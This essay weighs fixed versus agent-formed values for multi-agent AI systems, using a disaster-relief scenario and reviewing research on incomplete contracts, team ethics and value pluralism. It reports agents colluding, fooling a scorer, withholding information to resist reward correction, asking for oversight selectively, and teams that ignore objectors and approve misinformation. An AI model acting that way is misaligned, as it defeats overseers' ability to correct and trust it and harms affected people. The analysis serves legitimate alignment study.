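Making agents more transparent to one another can also make them harder to supervise. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they knew more about each other. Cooperation here represents collusion, such as two agents keeping quiet when they should report each other's misconduct. An overseer would therefore like to inspect the agents without letting them inspect one another, but agents that have to rely on each other for fuel need some way to check on each other.

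In the relief operation, the agents could submit their rules for sharing fuel as short programs. A neutral computer would show the programs to all four organisations and run them exactly as written. The organisations still wouldn't know what the agents want, but an agent that wanted to hoard fuel would have to find a way around a program that everyone had read.

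## Should AI agents form shared values, or should people fix them?

Even a program that everyone has read covers only the cases its writers thought of. Suppose the relief agents' program reserves the hub's fuel for flights to the worst-hit districts and doesn't mention ships. Then the crew of a hospital ship asks for some to keep the ship's generators running. The organisations could try to write fuller rules next time, or they could let the agents work out together what matters in a relief operation and apply that to new cases.

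### Why a written goal is never complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI agent's reward function with a contract between people. A complete contract would specify what someone receives for every possible action in every possible situation, so that they would always do best by serving their employer. Economists have long accepted that people can't write such contracts. For example, a promise to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention hurricanes or rot, but neither side expects the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

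Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers can't think of everything, and covering unlikely cases takes effort. Some things they care about are too hard to measure. Sometimes they leave a question open on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are the norm. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a designer would have to get the reward right for every pair of input and output.

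Rewarding whatever we can measure may make things worse. Economists give the example of teachers who receive bonuses for their pupils' test scores and then neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to test. A flat salary may work better. The relief coordinator's instruction to deliver as many tonnes as possible has the same fault. An agent with ten hours to divide between loading boxes and checking that the vaccines are still cold will spend all ten on loading if it is rewarded only for tonnes delivered.

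People get by with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A mover whose contract doesn't mention vases still walks around one in her path, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would probably feel ashamed. A robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and is rewarded only for moving them, would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI agents will also need a way to consult norms from outside their reward function.

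They don't want designers to build one community's norms into the agent, and they think doing so is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, perhaps nobody will care if the vase breaks. But if the patients regard the vase as sacred and believe that breaking it will make them sicker, then breaking it matters a great deal. The agent has to find out which norms apply where it is working.

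Values also change over time. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of growing concern for the environment, which a system with a static objective would miss. They add that one abstract value can support opposite decisions. Someone who cares about the community might defend a polluting factory because it provides jobs, or oppose it because it pollutes. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, likewise object to static representations of what people prefer. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, suggest that principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness may become insufficient as AI approaches and passes human abilities. (Their own alternative, Collective Agency, is still an objective that researchers chose.)

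Carichon and colleagues give a further reason specific to groups. Agents adapt to one another, so an agent that fits its user's values at first may not fit them after a month among other agents. They therefore want researchers to treat alignment as a social process that changes over time. By their definition, an agent in a society is aligned only if its objectives fit those of the other agents without upsetting the balance and variety of users' values or endangering humanity's wellbeing.

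These arguments show that somebody has to complete and update the agents' goals, but not that the agents should do it themselves. The mover avoids the vase because of norms that people made and enforce, and an agent that pays no damages and feels no shame may need a different reason to follow them. Carichon and colleagues propose checks on agents, including independent judges and penalties, and much of their paper warns about what agents might settle on together.

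When the hospital ship calls, the agents could ask their organisations what to do. This takes time, and it works only if the agents ask about the right things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider using an agent's willingness to ask for human input as a sign that it is well aligned, since a badly aligned agent has more to lose from being overruled. They also note that an agent could cheat by asking often when it expects people to agree with it and acting without asking otherwise.

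### What people can inspect and answer for

The best argument for fixing the goal is that people can read it, object to it and find out who is responsible for it. If the NGO's director signs an instruction to supply the capital first, the people in the cut-off valley know whom to blame. But if four agents arrive at the same priority over 300 messages, each organisation can say its agent only went along with the others. Carichon and colleagues point out that the law can't hold individual AI agents responsible, and that it tends to be unclear who is responsible when a group acts.

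Agreement among agents is also a poor substitute for human approval. Pricing agents have agreed at their customers' expense, and the agents in the July 2026 incident agreed on how to fool a scorer. Agents may also agree on something false. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes a paper, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, which found that teams left to organise themselves often did worse than their best member. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was. For example, if three relief agents guess that a damaged runway can bear 30 tonnes, and a fourth knows that the limit is 18, averaging the four figures gives 27.

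The main laboratories write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a published constitution, and OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec. Outsiders can read and criticise both. The documents don't settle every case, so the models still have to interpret a lot, but the companies, not the models, write the text.

One reply is that a fixed goal can be hard to correct. A capable agent that expects people to rewrite its reward function may withhold information to stop them, because pursuing the new function would earn it less reward under the current one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to renegotiating a contract, where the old terms determine how much it costs to buy the other side out. They think it may help to make the agent uncertain about its true reward, since people's corrections would then be useful to it. People control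 such an agent's goal without ever having fully written it down.

Another reply is that we can inspect a text without learning how a group of agents will act on it.

### When every agent follows the rules and the team doesn't

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Both did the same 12 tasks, each with a conflict between a business goal and ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

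In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on US federal agencies' actions against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly achieved by discriminating against borrowers. The team's managers, specialists and interns worked together by email. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal.

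The other two tasks were about software. In one, agents built a system to recommend news articles, and false articles attracted more views. In the other, they decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model graded the consultancy's proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning how well they fitted Claude's constitution. For the software tasks, the researchers could count views, false articles, costs and missed cases directly. All scores ran from 0 to 1. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents, on average. In the bank's case, EconoTimes reports that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

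The single agent's business score of 0.1 suggests that it hardly did what the client wanted. Single agents refused more often than teams did, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics. But the difference in refusals explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consultancy. The rest remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that answered the request. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found a gap, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

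Shen and colleagues read the agents' records to find out what went wrong. The managers had split each task into parts, and the agents that searched the web or made financial projections mostly didn't consider ethics, because their instructions didn't mention it. A single agent had to think about the whole problem. On the news task, single agents usually added safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, while teams almost never did.

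Some agents in the consultancy objected, but the others ignored their emails, stopped writing to them and carried on without them. Simply adding reviewers didn't close the gap. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without comment.

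A newer model, Opus 4.5, did much better on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows the team's score minus the single agent's.

| Task | Opus 4.1: business | Opus 4.1: ethics | Opus 4.5: business | Opus 4.5: ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

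On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved more ethically both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two stayed the same. The results also varied by developer. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini teams struggled to send emails in the right format. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers chose tasks in which acting ethically costs money, so we can't infer from the study how often current teams go wrong at work. The study does show that a team can ignore a standard its members follow when they work alone.

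Both sides can use this result. A supporter of fixed goals can say that the agents were left to decide how to treat an objection, and they decided badly. Their habit of cutting off objectors looks like a norm that nobody gave them. But people had also fixed these agents' values and set their common goal, and that was not enough. Developers would also have to fix rules for the team, such as which agent must consider the whole plan and what happens when an agent objects. In the relief operation, an agent whose only job is to find the cheapest route may never learn that the route bypasses the valley.

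### Living together without agreeing

Perhaps agents don't need shared values. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues criticise the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", their name for the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they had enough time and information. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names.

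Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) relies on this assumption. Under it, an AI would pursue what humanity would want if we knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues reply that some disagreements persist however much people learn and discuss. For example, people disagree about whether fair shares should be equal or depend on need or effort. Societies survive these disagreements through courts, parliaments, conventions and habits of compromise. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because the procedure was valid, or obey only because the state will enforce it. Either way, society can function while many of its members only act as if they agreed.

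Even goals that everyone seems to share can cause disputes once someone makes them precise. Leibo and colleagues give the example of preventing human extinction, which still requires people to decide which burdens are acceptable and who should bear them. Similarly, all four relief agents accept the goal of "effective aid delivery" until one asks whether a tonne of medicine for the valley is worth three for the capital.

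Leibo and colleagues therefore want AI systems to behave appropriately for their setting. An assistant that helps comedians can risk a joke that would be unacceptable from a technical-support assistant. They propose four principles:

- Systems should know more about the setting they work in, such as the place, people's roles and local customs.
- Communities should be able to adapt the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
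- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Several overlapping authorities should share the decisions, from users and app developers to platforms and regulators.

They reject the charge of relativism because, although norms may differ from place to place, we can still study which ways of handling conflict work. They also accept that peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held procedural rules and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, which is more agreement than the quilt metaphor suggests. The relief agents could disagree forever about need and cost, but they would all have to accept the same way of settling a dispute over the last two tonnes of fuel.

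A harder objection is that powerful AI systems could manipulate the approval and disapproval they learn from. Leibo and colleagues want feedback from many independent sources that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, and institutions that stop any person, system or coalition from gaining overwhelming power. They describe this goal more than how to reach it. Human institutions also depend on a rough balance between many separate people. Copies of one model could work for the user, the platform and the regulator at once, so these formally separate authorities might share the same blind spots.

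### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also doubt that people will agree on one scale of values, but they put more trust in explicit agreement. They reject the idea that an AI system should add up everyone's preferences and maximise the total, because preferences change and often conflict, and even one person can find some options hard to compare. They also argue that no company or government with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. The system would concentrate enormous power, and everyone else might end up living by its creators' values.

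Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people with a stake in the system have negotiated. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit that it isn't sure what its user wants, leave difficult personal choices to the user and refuse to harm others. The researchers argue that much current training already works this way. When developers ask people which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful, they are asking which answer better meets a standard, not what those people want for themselves.

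A negotiated standard doesn't have to follow the majority. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over whether a model can write out their stories, even though most users might enjoy that ability. When deciding what counts as harmful, developers could give more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

This approach handles the hospital ship fairly well. Suppose the organisations had agreed that whoever manages fuel in a disaster must put immediate danger to life ahead of the delivery schedule. The agents could then give the ship its two tonnes without forming any new value, even though no one had thought of ships. But Shen and colleagues' results suggest that if each agent has a standard only for its own narrow role, the team may still neglect whatever no role covers.

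Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three answers for when the parties can't agree on a standard. The system could follow norms that people *would* agree on, which is how we often fill gaps in contracts. If its work hardly affects anyone else, each party can use its own system. If it could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. This last case matters most, but their answer to it is the weakest, because someone who profits from harming others has little reason to negotiate. They can fairly reply that adding up preferences would be no easier, since the parties would then have to agree on how much each person's preferences count.

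### Who guides the values that guide the agents?

Values that develop need something to guide them. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* calls this guide a "meta-function" and proposes designing it. The paper argues that there is a substantial probability that artificial general intelligence would have changing aims, and that alignment researchers should prepare for this now.

But designers also write the meta-function, the rule for developing goals, in advance. If they can't foresee every case when they write a goal, they can't when they write this rule either. They could let the agents revise the rule, but the agents would then need another rule for revising it, and so on.

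We can write the meta-function as M:

vₜ₊₁ = M(vₜ, xₜ)

Here vₜ is the agents' values at time t, and xₜ is what they learn or hear at that time. A fixed value is the special case where M(v, x) = v, so nothing the agents learn or hear changes it. People therefore supply a rule in both designs.

The rule agents use to revise their values can matter more than the values they start with. Suppose the relief agents have to decide how much weight to give need relative to speed, and they start with 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Residents of the affected districts would choose 0.8. One rule has each agent adopt the group's average, while another has each agent move halfway towards what the residents say. The table shows the agents' average weight.

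| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the group | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow the residents | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Under the first rule, the agents end up agreeing completely on a value that the residents reject. Under the second, they approach 0.8 from any starting point, and if the residents change their minds, the agents follow. The designer of the second rule still fixed whose opinion counts, though not the weight itself.

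This rule has a weak point too. If the agents choose which residents to ask, they might ask only people near the airport, who are already well supplied and would say 0.4. The agents would then settle on 0.4 without breaking their rule. So the designer also has to decide who selects the residents, and the regress seems to start again.

People often stop a similar regress by giving someone the authority to decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete because they expect a court to fill the gap later, when it knows more. The court can do this without having a rule for every case, and without the parties knowing in advance what it will decide. Similarly, the last rule for a group of agents could give a body of people the authority to decide, rather than specify a value. That body can make mistakes, but others can appeal its decisions or replace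 its members.

The two designs still differ despite the regress. With a fixed goal, people can at least read the goal before the agents start. With a rule, they also have to predict where it will lead, which can be difficult, as with the groups that all settled on the letter M even though single agents had no preference for it. People can make this easier by limiting how far the values can move. For example, the organisations could let the agents adjust the weight on need but never let it fall below 0.5. People would fix the limit and the agents would form the exact weight, so people could argue about each separately.

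### Who should take part?

Tzeng and Dignum leave open whose values should come first in a system of many agents, and who should decide. In their example, a city is planning how to use its land. Planners, developers, campaigners and residents explain what they want, comment on a draft plan and negotiate changes before the planner revises it. AI agents could help by showing where people's values conflict, but the people take part in the process themselves.

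The simplest option is to let the agents decide alone. This makes sense for matters that hardly affect anyone else, such as the format of their messages or the order in which they check in. It makes much less sense for choosing how much weight to give need, because that determines who gets medicine.

The organisations that the agents act for have a stronger claim, since they pay for the operation and have to answer for it. Under the relief operation's rules for revision, they already have the final say over whom it serves. Agreement among agents leaves a gap in responsibility, which the organisations can fill by approving what the agents agree on. But the people in the valley, whom none of the agents act for, would still have no say.

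That leaves everyone the decision affects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that agents should follow standards every stakeholder could reasonably accept, and that people will need new institutions for this. Giving everybody a vote isn't enough. If 900,000 people live in the capital and 6,000 in the valley, majority rule would let the capital take everything, but a veto for the valley would let it hold up every flight. Guaranteeing each district a minimum and voting on the rest would avoid both results, though somebody would still have to set the minimum.

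Another difficulty is that nobody can hold a public consultation in the first 72 hours after an earthquake. Relief organisations could negotiate the standards beforehand with people in earthquake-prone regions. During the operation, a few local representatives could have the right to object to a plan and get a quick answer from a person. Afterwards, residents could review what the agents did and change the standards for next time.

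While the valley's phones are down, the agents may have to guess what the residents would say. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for norms that people would hypothetically accept, but the agents' guesses about this may be unreliable. When language models stood in for survey respondents, they often disagreed even about which preferences were most common, and agents that are short of fuel have a reason to guess that the residents don't need much. The organisations could require the agents to mark every such guess in their records and to ask the residents as soon as the phones work again.
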